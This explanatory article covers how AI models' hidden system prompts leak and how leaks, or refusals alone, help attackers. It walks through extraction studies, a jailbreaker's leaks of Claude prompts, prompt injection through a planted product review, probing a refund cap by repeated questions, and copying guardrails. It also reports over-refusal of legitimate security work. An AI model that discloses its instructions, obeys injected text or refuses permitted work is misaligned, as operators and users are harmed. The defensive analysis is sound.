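# How leaked AI instructions help attackers avoid refusals, and what limits the damage

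## What are an assistant's hidden instructions, and where do refusals come from?

An AI assistant is a language model that a company has set up to answer people in conversation. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Commercial assistants commonly run with a system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The operator is the person or business, such as a bank or online shop, that deploys the model in a product. The prompt may set the assistant's name and tone, describe the tools it can use and state what it must decline. Users normally can't see the system prompt, but system prompts do leak, and someone who has the text can plan around the rules instead of guessing at them. How much this helps depends on what the text controls, because the system prompt is only one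 of several sources of an assistant's refusals.

### Who writes the system prompt

More than one party can add hidden text to the same conversation. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, sorts messages by author. OpenAI writes "system" messages, the customer who builds an application writes "developer" messages, and the end user writes "user" messages. When messages conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. "Root" rules rank above all three, and no message can override them. Users may not know that system and developer messages exist, and developers may not know about OpenAI's system messages. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release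 Notes* (2026), so the details of the 2025 edition may have changed.

In its guide to Harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) notes that the developer message is what people normally mean by "system prompt". Ordinary usage doesn't distinguish between developer messages and system prompts, and for most purposes that does no harm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also distinguishes among itself, the operators who build on its programming interface (API), and end users. Its own apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains, but updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core text but not others, including those for chats with web search turned on. In September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude where a rule missing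 from the published text had come from. The reply described a core prompt followed by extra blocks for memory, web search, file creation and other features enabled in the session. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic says about differing versions. The system prompt of a large product is probably several texts combined, and a leak may contain only some of them.

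### One stream of text

Before the model runs, software joins the system prompt, the earlier messages and the user's latest message into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Harmony format, each message begins with short markers that name its author's role. Apart from these markers, the operator's instructions and the user's question are one continuous text.

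*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) defines the input as $x = s \| u$, where $s$ is the developer's trusted instructions, $u$ is the untrusted user content and $\|$ means joining end to end. An embedding function $E$ turns each token into a list of numbers, and the model works on the sequence $E(x_1), E(x_2), \dots$ Each token comes from a trusted or an untrusted source, but $E$ takes only the token itself as its argument. The word "refund" therefore gets the same numbers from $E$ whether the shop or the customer wrote it.

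Role markers do help, because developers train models to give more weight to text that follows a higher-ranking marker. But that weighting is only a learned tendency, and the markers are tokens like the rest of the prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the input separately as data, which the database engine never executes. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, and David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely.

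### Four sources of a refusal

An invented example makes the sources easier to tell apart. A shop sells kitchenware online and runs an assistant on its website. The system prompt contains five rules:

1. Do not refund more than £50 on an order.
2. If the goods arrived damaged, refund the full price, even above £50.
3. Do not discuss other customers or their orders.
4. Do not give links to websites other than the shop's own.
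5. When you decline, reply only: "Sorry, I can't help with that."

Suppose a customer asks the assistant how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, and it declines. None of the five rules mentions poison. The refusal comes from **trained behaviour**. The model's developer trained it in advance to decline such requests in any product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the behaviour OpenAI aims for in training into hard rules, which neither users nor operators can override, and defaults, which they can. Anthropic uses a long document of intended values in training, and its *Claude’s constitution* (2026) says this document directly shapes how the model behaves. Neither company presents the result as complete. OpenAI says that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

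A second customer wants £80 back for a saucepan that works. The assistant declines because of **a rule in the system prompt**, which it reads along with the customer's message. No developer trained the model on this shop's £50 cap. The operator can change such a rule by editing a line of text, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, observed that system prompts may change rapidly.

A **guardrail** is a safeguard outside the main model, such as a filter, that checks inputs or outputs. If the shop ran one, the guardrail might withhold a reply containing a home address after the model had written it. A guardrail doesn't always lead to a refusal. Anthropic has described safeguards on one of its models that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, for an answer. These safeguards are triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes catch harmless requests.

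Last, the refund has to go through a payment system, where the shop's programmers could add code that rejects any refund over £50 unless a member of staff has logged the damage. This is **a deterministic check**, meaning program code that allows or blocks an action by a fixed rule, whatever the model outputs. A customer might talk the assistant into promising £80 and still receive nothing. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, recommends that operators enforce critical controls this way rather than rely on the model.

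| Source of the refusal | Where it sits | What a leaked system prompt exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained behaviour | The model's weights | Nothing directly, though a prompt may restate a trained rule |
| Rule in the system prompt | Text before the conversation | The full wording |
| Guardrail | A separate filter or model | At most, that it exists |
| Deterministic check | The application's code | At most, a limit that the operator also wrote into the prompt |

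The "at most" entries are real possibilities. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which the company published itself, lists six reminders or warnings that the model may receive when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) fires or some other condition holds. Two are called "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder". Readers of the list learn roughly what Anthropic watches for, but the names alone do not show what sets off a warning.

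A refusal can also have two sources. The same prompt forbids help with making weapons, and the model's training almost certainly does too, so an attacker who got past the written rule would still face the trained refusal. But only the prompt enforces the shop's £50 cap, unless the shop has also put it into code. Leaks seem likely to matter most for rules of this kind, which operators write for their own business and no developer has trained into the model.

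### The parts of a refusal condition

A refusal condition is a rule that states when the assistant must decline a request. It must have a trigger, which is the feature of a request that makes the rule apply. In the shop's third rule, the trigger is a question about another customer. A refusal condition may also have exceptions, which are stated circumstances in which the assistant allows a request it would otherwise refuse. Rule 2, for example, has an exception for damaged goods.

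A numerical limit makes a trigger exact. If the cap is £50, a refund of £50 is allowed but one of £50.01 is not. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. It also gives an example of a fixed reply, which the assistant must use whenever a user asks for information about another user. The shop's rule 5 similarly sets a fixed reply for all its refusals.

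Priority decides which rule wins when two apply. The words "even above £50" settle whether rule 1 or rule 2 wins, but the instructions don't say how to choose between rules 2 and 3. If a customer reports that a casserole dish, a present from a friend, arrived in pieces, the refund is due, but arranging it means discussing the friend's order. OpenAI's order of authority does not help, because it ranks messages by author and, for messages of equal rank, prefers the later one. Both rules are in the same message, so the model has to work out what the shop would want.

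Real refusal conditions can be much more elaborate. Under the copyright condition in Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, the model declines to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, except for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. It relies on its own knowledge of the work's date rather than the user's claim, and declines when unsure. It then declines narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. Instead of giving a fixed reply, it offers to describe or analyse the work. The shop's prompt has no rule about whether to accept a customer's word, so it is unclear whether simply saying that a pan arrived dented is enough to qualify for the damaged-goods exception.

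### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user.

The shop customer who wanted the poisonous gas might attempt a jailbreak by asking again with the request wrapped in a story, hoping to avoid the trained refusal. This has little to do with the shop's five rules. In a prompt injection, somebody might post a product review that tells the assistant to send shoppers to another website. When an innocent customer asks whether a frying pan is any good, the assistant reads the reviews and includes the link in its answer. The answer contains nothing dangerous in itself, but the assistant has broken rule 4 by following a stranger's instructions. David C's example of prompt injection is a job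 applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening model approves it.

Under OpenAI's levels of authority, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, so an injection hidden in a review succeeds when the model obeys that text anyway. A jailbreak differs because the user does have authority, but gets something the root rules deny to everyone.

The field uses these terms more loosely. OWASP's one-line definition of prompt injection, user prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, is broad enough to include jailbreaks, and a single input can be both. Neither term fits well when a customer falsely reports a broken saucepan. The assistant correctly applies the shop's exception based on the false report, so the customer has not overridden anyone's instructions or obtained forbidden content.

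*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by the industry consortium MLCommons, gives the most current definitions for measurement. It distinguishes three terms. A hazard is a potential source or category of harm, such as a privacy violation. An attack is the mechanism someone uses to bring about the harmful behaviour, such as role-play. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity. People can use the same attack for many hazards, so a result for role-play in general reveals little about role-play aimed at getting customers' addresses.

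The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. In the benchmark it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{responses under attack that violate the standard}}{\text{responses under attack that were evaluated}}$$

This number should be compared with a baseline, because models sometimes comply with undisguised harmful requests. Maple and colleagues sent 264 plainly worded hazardous requests to eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), then sent them again, disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the attacks added about 7.6 percentage points, less than half of the 18.65%. The effect varied widely by category. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly.

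Even these figures are rough. Measured against human labels, the team's automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the main run, because it flagged less than 37.9% of all responses there, so the size of the error in that run is unclear. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

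Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require that the response achieve the harmful aim. In the shop example, an attack seeking an £80 refund might pass the first test because the assistant left out its fixed refusal sentence, and the second because it promised the money. It would pass the third only if the promise was worth something to the customer. For this reason alone, two studies of the same attack on the same model could report very different success rates.

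The MLCommons figures also describe attackers who send a single message, with no access to the system prompt and no chance to adjust after a refusal.

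## How do hidden instructions become known?

Outsiders get system prompts in three main ways: a developer publishes the text, a model discloses it in conversation, or someone finds it in software shipped to users. They can also work out some rules from an assistant's behaviour without seeing any text. The source affects how reliable the text is. A published prompt comes from the people who wrote it, and a prompt found in shipped software is part of the product. A prompt recited by a model could be exact, paraphrased or partly invented, and usually only the operator can tell which.

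### Publication and shipped software

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its published Claude prompts online. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) turned these versions into a record of changes, which shows, for example, that the copyright condition in the Fable 5.1 prompt was new in that release. Anyone can therefore see which refusal conditions the company has just added or reworded. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts of Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office work.

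A published prompt can reveal as much about refusals as a leaked one. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a rule on doses of children's medicines that applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child, and exempts health professionals asking for their work. Anyone can read both the trigger and the exception. The same prompt tells the model to decline all work on malicious code, even for educational purposes.

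Other companies have published prompts too. xAI put the prompt for its Grok assistant on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, coding assistants from Google and OpenAI, are open source, so anyone can read the prompts in their code.

Claude Code is an example of the shipped-software route. Users install it on their own computers, and the package includes its prompts. A group called Piebald AI recovered them and posted them online, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) later used that text to check their results in *Just Ask*. An operator whose assistant runs entirely on its own servers, as the kitchenware shop's might, doesn't face this risk, but its prompt can still leak through the model.

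### From Bing to Claude Fable 5.2

The first widely reported leak came in February 2023. Days after Microsoft launched a chat version of its Bing search engine, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu posted the chatbot's hidden instructions, including its internal codename, "Sydney". Microsoft confirmed they were genuine.

Researchers soon found similar weaknesses in other AI products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) recounts several earlier results. In 2023 a team tried an attack called HouYi on 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 of them vulnerable, though the weaknesses included free use of the underlying model as well as theft of the prompt. A 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, assistants that people configure on OpenAI's platform, judged 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction. By then people were collecting leaked prompts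 on GitHub. The collections cover Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other products, and have over 137,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks.

In 2026 leaks have followed new models within hours. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, posted a prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site also known as Ifeng. Pliny did the same for Fable 5.2 in November, a little over two hours after the launch, as 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) describes. Together the two reports give these sizes:

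| Model | Release | Leaked text, in characters | Prompt Anthropic published, in characters | Tools described in the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | About 120,000 | Not given | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Over 275,000 | About 27,000 | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 953,659 | 31,881 | 128 |

### How much did Anthropic leave out?

By these figures, the published prompt for Fable 5.2 is about 3.3% as long as the leaked text. This does not mean that Anthropic hid 97% of its rules.

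The two texts may belong to different products. Anthropic describes its published prompts as the core text for the Claude website and mobile apps, while Pliny reportedly obtained the longer text through Claude Code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the launch to 9 November. Both character counts come from 凤凰网, whose report quotes no confirmation from Anthropic that the leaked text is genuine.

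Most of the leaked file also has little to do with refusals. About 330,000 characters describe the 128 tools, and another 428,000 make up 44 manuals for particular jobs, such as editing a spreadsheet or phoning a restaurant to book a table. The description of one tool for displaying web pages is 37,794 characters long, longer than the whole published prompt. The remaining 196,000 or so characters cover behaviour, memory and safety. It is fairer to compare only this part with the published prompt, and it is still about six times as long.

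The model also probably never reads the whole file at once. At roughly four characters per token, the file is about 240,000 tokens long, nearly a quarter of the million that Fable 5.2 can take in. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% because the Fable 5 models work better with a smaller one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. That is hard to reconcile with a prompt of nearly a million characters. Perhaps the software loads most tools and manuals only when a task calls for them.

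The leaked text contains refusal conditions. According to 凤凰网, the model must decline to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords and card numbers, even when the user authorises it. It must also ignore any message in Anthropic's name saying that safety limits no longer apply. This second rule was already largely public, because the published Opus 5 prompt says that Anthropic never sends messages that loosen the model's restrictions. The file also says that attempts to delete files from the user's computer return an error until the user approves. This appears to be a deterministic check, so a reader of the leak learns that it exists but can't get past it by persuading the model.

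### The study of 41 models

Individual leaks don't show how often models disclose their hidden instructions. In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues tried to recover these instructions from 41 commercial models. They used an AI coding agent that chose from a fixed list of 28 strategies and, after each attempt, updated its estimate of which ones worked on that model. The agent had up to 20 attempts per model and only the access a customer has. The team reported success on all 41 models.

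"Success" has an unusual meaning here. Most of the companies had not published their prompts, so the team usually had nothing to compare an extracted text with. It measured instead whether a model's answers agreed with one another. A separate embedding model turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their arrows. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as the $i$-th numbers in the two lists, this is

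$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

which is close to 1 when the answers mean nearly the same thing. The team calculated this for repeated uses of one strategy and again for different strategies, and averaged the two results:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{\text{same}} + C_{\text{different}}\right)$$

An extraction succeeded if $C$ was at least 0.7. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, scored 0.846 and 0.809, which average to 0.828.

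The 100% success rate depends heavily on that threshold. It falls to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% (19 of the 41 models) at 0.85.

The main problem is that answers can agree and still be wrong, which a stricter threshold would not solve. In the paper's worked example, an unnamed model twice describes itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, made by "Company Y", that declines harmful requests. The two descriptions score 0.891, well above the threshold, although almost any commercial assistant would describe itself this way. The study also contains direct evidence of consistent false answers. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never gave the right one however the team asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text generated by other companies' models.

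Some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt. The team reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' programming interfaces, and Anthropic states that its app prompts do not apply to its programming interface. Some companies may still add hidden text to these requests, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows OpenAI to do so. If no one had added any, the "extracted" text could only be the model's account of its trained behaviour. The 100% figure doesn't separate these cases.

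Most of the extractions counted in the team's success rate were weak by its own grading. The team classed only one extraction (2%), from Grok, as verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases with specific rules and priorities, and the remaining 68% were weak summaries that gave a basic identity and generic guidelines. So about 13 of the 41 models disclosed something an attacker could use to plan an attack, while the other 28 mostly described a typical commercial assistant.

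### Checks against known prompts

Where the true prompt was available, the extractions were often good. Zheng and colleagues' text for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. For a part of Claude Code that searches files, the similarity to Piebald AI's text was 0.94, and both versions had the same ban on changing files. The method scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI but only 0.671 on Codex CLI. In tests with known prompts, agreement between answers rose and fell with accuracy (a correlation of 0.94). This is fair evidence that the method finds a prompt when there is one, but it doesn't show that agreement would be low if there were no prompt.

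In the study, Claude Code disclosed its prompt at the first request. It hands parts of a job to subagents, which are helper models with their own prompts. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed their prompts when Claude Code asked. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. The longer ones did not appear harder to recover, with agreement of 0.93 to 0.95 for the three longest and 0.90 to 0.91 for the two shortest. Five prompts from one product are too few to show whether this holds in general, and high agreement doesn't prove that the recovered text is accurate.

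A single request was enough to extract the hidden instructions from 33 of the 41 models. The other eight, mostly OpenAI's, required a longer conversation. The 12 models whose files are not public took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for six community-modified models.

The full system did only somewhat better than a plain request for the prompt, and only when it had enough attempts. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the plain request reached a similarity of 0.801. The full system reached 0.756 with three attempts, 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten.

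### What the recovered prompts contained

Zheng and colleagues then analysed 46 texts, 41 from the models and five from Claude Code. They report that 91% stated explicit priorities and 96% had a structured section of constraints. The 91% figure conflicts with their breakdown of ten representative models. All ten have constraints, but only five have a hierarchy of priorities and only four have refusal templates (set ways of declining). If five of the 46 texts lack priorities, at most 89% can state them. The team may have counted looser statements of priority for one figure than for the other. The lower count matters more to an attacker, because a general statement that safety comes first doesn't reveal which rule takes precedence in a particular conflict.

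The team also counted how many texts contained an absolute prohibition in each of seven categories:

| Prohibited category | Share of recovered texts |
| --- | --- |
| Illegal activity | 83% |
| Privacy violations, including publishing someone's personal details | 78% |
| Violence or physical harm | 63% |
| Self-harm or suicide | 48% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 46% |
| Fraud or impersonation | 37% |
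| Child sexual abuse material | 20% |

The table is best read as a record of what models mention when someone asks about their rules. Zheng and colleagues read its uneven coverage as a sign that many providers lack comprehensive safety policies, but the data don't support that. Most of the texts are weak summaries, and a model that sums up its rules in a few lines may well mention illegal activity and leave out fraud. The team suspects an undercount in the last category, because developers use varied terms for it. Even a rule that is missing from a prompt may be present in training. It is very unlikely that four in five of these systems would produce child sexual abuse material on request.

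The main Claude Code prompt, one of the more specific texts, allowed help with authorised security testing and hacking competitions, but not with destructive techniques or attacks that overload a service. An outsider who reads it knows both what the rule forbids and which circumstances make a request acceptable.

### Does it help to tell the model to keep quiet?

An operator's obvious response is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this on four models. They had written the prompts themselves, so they could compare each extraction with the true text, where lower similarity means better protection. They tested each model with no protection, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long description of known attacks and how to respond to them.

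| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | Description of known attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by 6.0%, and well over half of that fall came from Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed slightly more with the instruction, though the difference of 0.016 could easily be chance. Describing the attacks lowered the average by 18.4% and helped on all four models. However, the description covered largely the same strategies that the attacking agent used, which favoured the defence, so an attacker with a new approach might do better.

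These percentages are based on similarity, which compares the general meaning of two texts and captures little detail, so they don't show how much of the prompt stayed secret. If the kitchenware shop's assistant disclosed a refund cap of £500 instead of £50, the score would hardly change, but a customer who relied on that figure would be badly misled. An extraction could also score poorly overall and still contain the damaged-goods exception, which might be the only line a dishonest customer wanted.

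Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided this problem by using a secret that could be checked exactly. In a study from November 2026, they gave each of 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code, with instructions never to reveal it to anyone in any form and to refuse politely if asked. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. Software hid the code from the agent, and only an exact match counted.

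The team got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. It discarded 17 models and had not yet succeeded with the remaining 50. Because the team knew the code in advance, it could tell that the disclosures were real, which makes this result firmer than the 100% in the January study. But a single disclosure counted as success, however many attempts had failed before it, so 82% is the share of models that disclosed the code at least once, not the chance that a given attempt works. The catalogue also includes many cheap or specialised models, such as ones hobbyists have adapted for role-play, and each counts as much as a leading assistant with millions of users.

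Every model had instructions to protect the code, so the study can't show how much the instructions helped. Though firm and detailed, they failed at least once on about four in five models. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts. They also caution against treating the models that kept the code as secure, since an untried attack might still work on them.

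## What can be learned from refusals alone, without a leak?

An assistant's behaviour gives information about its rules even if it never discloses its system prompt. Each refusal or answer shows whether a request is forbidden or permitted. OWASP thinks attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching the results, though it gives no measurements. How much they can work out depends mostly on the kind of rule.

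### Ten answers for a refund cap

Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund cap could be any whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,024. To find it, a customer first asks whether the shop would refund £513. A yes puts the cap between £513 and £1,024, and a no puts it between £1 and £512, so 512 possibilities remain either way. Each further question about the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities again, and because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten answers leave only one. With the shop's real cap of £50, the customer would hear no to £513, £257, £129 and £65, yes to £33 and £49, no to £57, £53 and £51, and finally yes to £50.

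In general, finding a limit with $N$ possible values takes $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Finding a more precise limit therefore takes few extra answers. A cap set to the penny has 102,400 possible values in the same range, but takes only 17 answers to find.

A leaked prompt gives the number at once, along with the exception for damaged goods, which this search would miss because the customer never asked about damage. For this rule, the exception is probably the more valuable part of a leak, since it is easy to ask ten questions to find the number.

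The search does assume that the assistant applies the cap consistently, and models often apply rules inconsistently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got different outcomes on different runs, such as a refusal on one and full compliance on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. If each answer about the refund cap were right with that probability, independently of the others, the chance of ten right answers would be

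$$0.925^{10} \approx 0.46$$

and one wrong answer is enough to send the search into the wrong half of the range. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance to about 85%, at a cost of thirty questions. A £50 cap is much clearer than the rules behind Larsen's harmful requests, so the real error rate is probably lower.

If the shop's payment code enforces the cap, the same request always gets the same answer, so the search reliably finds the cap. But knowing the cap doesn't let the customer exceed it, because the code will still enforce it.

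### Why rules about meaning are harder

Halving works because amounts of money have an order. If the shop refuses to refund £60, it will also refuse £70, so one answer settles hundreds of cases. The requests covered by the shop's rule against discussing other customers have no such order. If the assistant won't say whether a neighbour bought a blender, an attacker still doesn't know whether it will confirm that a friend has sent a present, say how many people bought a certain pan, or read out a review signed with a full name.

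If ten yes-or-no features describe each request, such as whether it names a person or mentions an address, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of request. A rule could allow or forbid each kind, so there are $2^{1{,}024}$ possible rules. A yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the remaining rules, so the customer would need 1,024 answers instead of ten to be sure of finding the right one. Real rules are far more regular than most of these, which allows shortcuts, but the customer also has to guess which features matter, and ordinary language has many more than ten.

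The shop's fixed reply makes things harder still, because the customer can't tell from it which rule applied.

Outsiders can find tendencies in what models refuse without a leak. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, where every request had a legitimate purpose. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests with equivalent meaning and none of those words. Vocabulary therefore affects refusals, but the models answered about 70% of the requests that contained such words, so a rule that they refuse security vocabulary would be wrong more often than right.

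Answers also seem to be least consistent where a rule is vague. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fell into the same category. By that test, 89.3% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models don't clearly class reproducing copyrighted text as harmful or harmless. Someone trying to find where copyright refusals begin would get contradictory answers near that point.

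But an attacker may not need to find the whole boundary. Long before chatbots, security researchers studied this problem in programs that sort items into allowed and forbidden, such as spam filters. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) notes that estimating a full boundary is generally hard, and looks instead for one allowed item close to the forbidden item the attacker wanted. For some classifiers, the number of queries this takes grows only moderately with the number of features. A related paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), finds that evasion can be efficient even for classifiers that attackers generally can't reverse-engineer efficiently.

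These results rely on assumptions that rules about meaning may not satisfy. One side of the boundary must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on that side never leaves it. The attacker also needs a numerical measure of how far an item is from the one they wanted. The basic point still applies to the shop, because a dishonest customer wants only one refund and doesn't need to learn the whole policy.

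### Copying a guardrail for under $85

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the whole boundary by training a small open-weight model to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, without inside access. They reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees, not counting the cost of their own server, which had four graphics processors.

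The 92% rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values, covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. It doesn't show that the copy recovered 92% of the hidden rules, because the team didn't have the real rules to compare it with. Two models can agree that privacy matters and still disagree about whether to refuse a particular request. The team also doesn't report how the copy scored on this test before its training. The copy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe and helpful, so it might have scored well from the start.

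The copy matched ChatGPT less closely in tests of actual behaviour. When LlamaGuard, a separate safety model, scored responses to jailbreak attempts for toxicity, ChatGPT got 0.025 and its copy got 0.201, eight times as much. The best rival copying method got 0.254, so the new method did better, but its copy was still much closer to the rival's than to ChatGPT. The gap was smaller for prompt injections, at 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the copy. When GPT-4o judged the same injection tests, the copy scored lower than ChatGPT (0.470 against 0.528).

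Scores like these could match even if the copy and the original refused quite different requests. An attacker would want to know how often the two make the same decision on the same request, but Yao and colleagues don't report that figure in their main results.

The study is also weak evidence about what refusals alone reveal, because the copy learned from scores the target systems gave its replies, and a score carries more information than a yes or no. The method produces a rough stand-in for the target, on which an attacker could practise without the operator noticing, but not a text with triggers and exceptions that someone could read and plan around.

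### Auditing for undisclosed rules

Auditors can use the same kind of inference to find out which subjects a model avoids, since developers don't always disclose this. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) call this task refusal discovery in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They count a topic as refused if the model declines at least half of a set of test requests about it.

They first tried their method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety-training data gave them 36 topics to check against. In their abstract, they report that the method found 31, but their breakdown by category adds up to 30, which also fits the 83% they report. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28. Both approaches found all 16 topics related to harm, such as privacy and misinformation. Most of the misses were requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share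 a dream. Topics with obvious names seem easier to find than refusals that depend on the style of a request.

In DeepSeek-R1-70B, the team's method found refusals that direct questions had missed, on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan and human rights. Other researchers have since found that most of DeepSeek-R1's refusals are political rather than about safety, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

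The company Perplexity retrained the DeepSeek model to remove the censorship, then checked the new version, R1-1776, with a fixed set of questions and found none. Rager and colleagues' most practical finding was that a compressed version of R1-1776, which stores the model's weights with less precision, refused ten groups of political topics that the uncompressed version answered. Perplexity's public API was running the compressed version, so an auditor who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed the problem. Perplexity had fixed it by 8 April 2025.

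Rager and colleagues can't tell whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised too broadly from its training. Their method also needs a form of access that most commercial APIs don't offer, and finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, a broader category than refusals. They found that auditors' success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made them harder still to audit. Attackers who try to map a model's refusals presumably face similar limits.

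### Should an assistant explain its refusals?

When an assistant explains a refusal, honest and dishonest users can both learn how to get around it. Suppose a customer asks for an £80 refund on a saucepan that arrived broken, but forgets to mention the damage. If the assistant says only "Sorry, I can't help with that", the customer may well give up. If it adds that refunds above £50 are only for damaged goods, the customer can report the damage and get the money. The same explanation tells a customer with an undamaged saucepan to claim that it arrived broken.

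In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 responses to requests with innocent or malicious motives. They liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Explained refusals came in between and scored particularly well on transparency. The best-rated alternative to a full answer was a vague, general reply that never openly refused. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Such a reply gives an attacker a less clear signal than an open refusal, but an honest user may not realise that the assistant has held something back.

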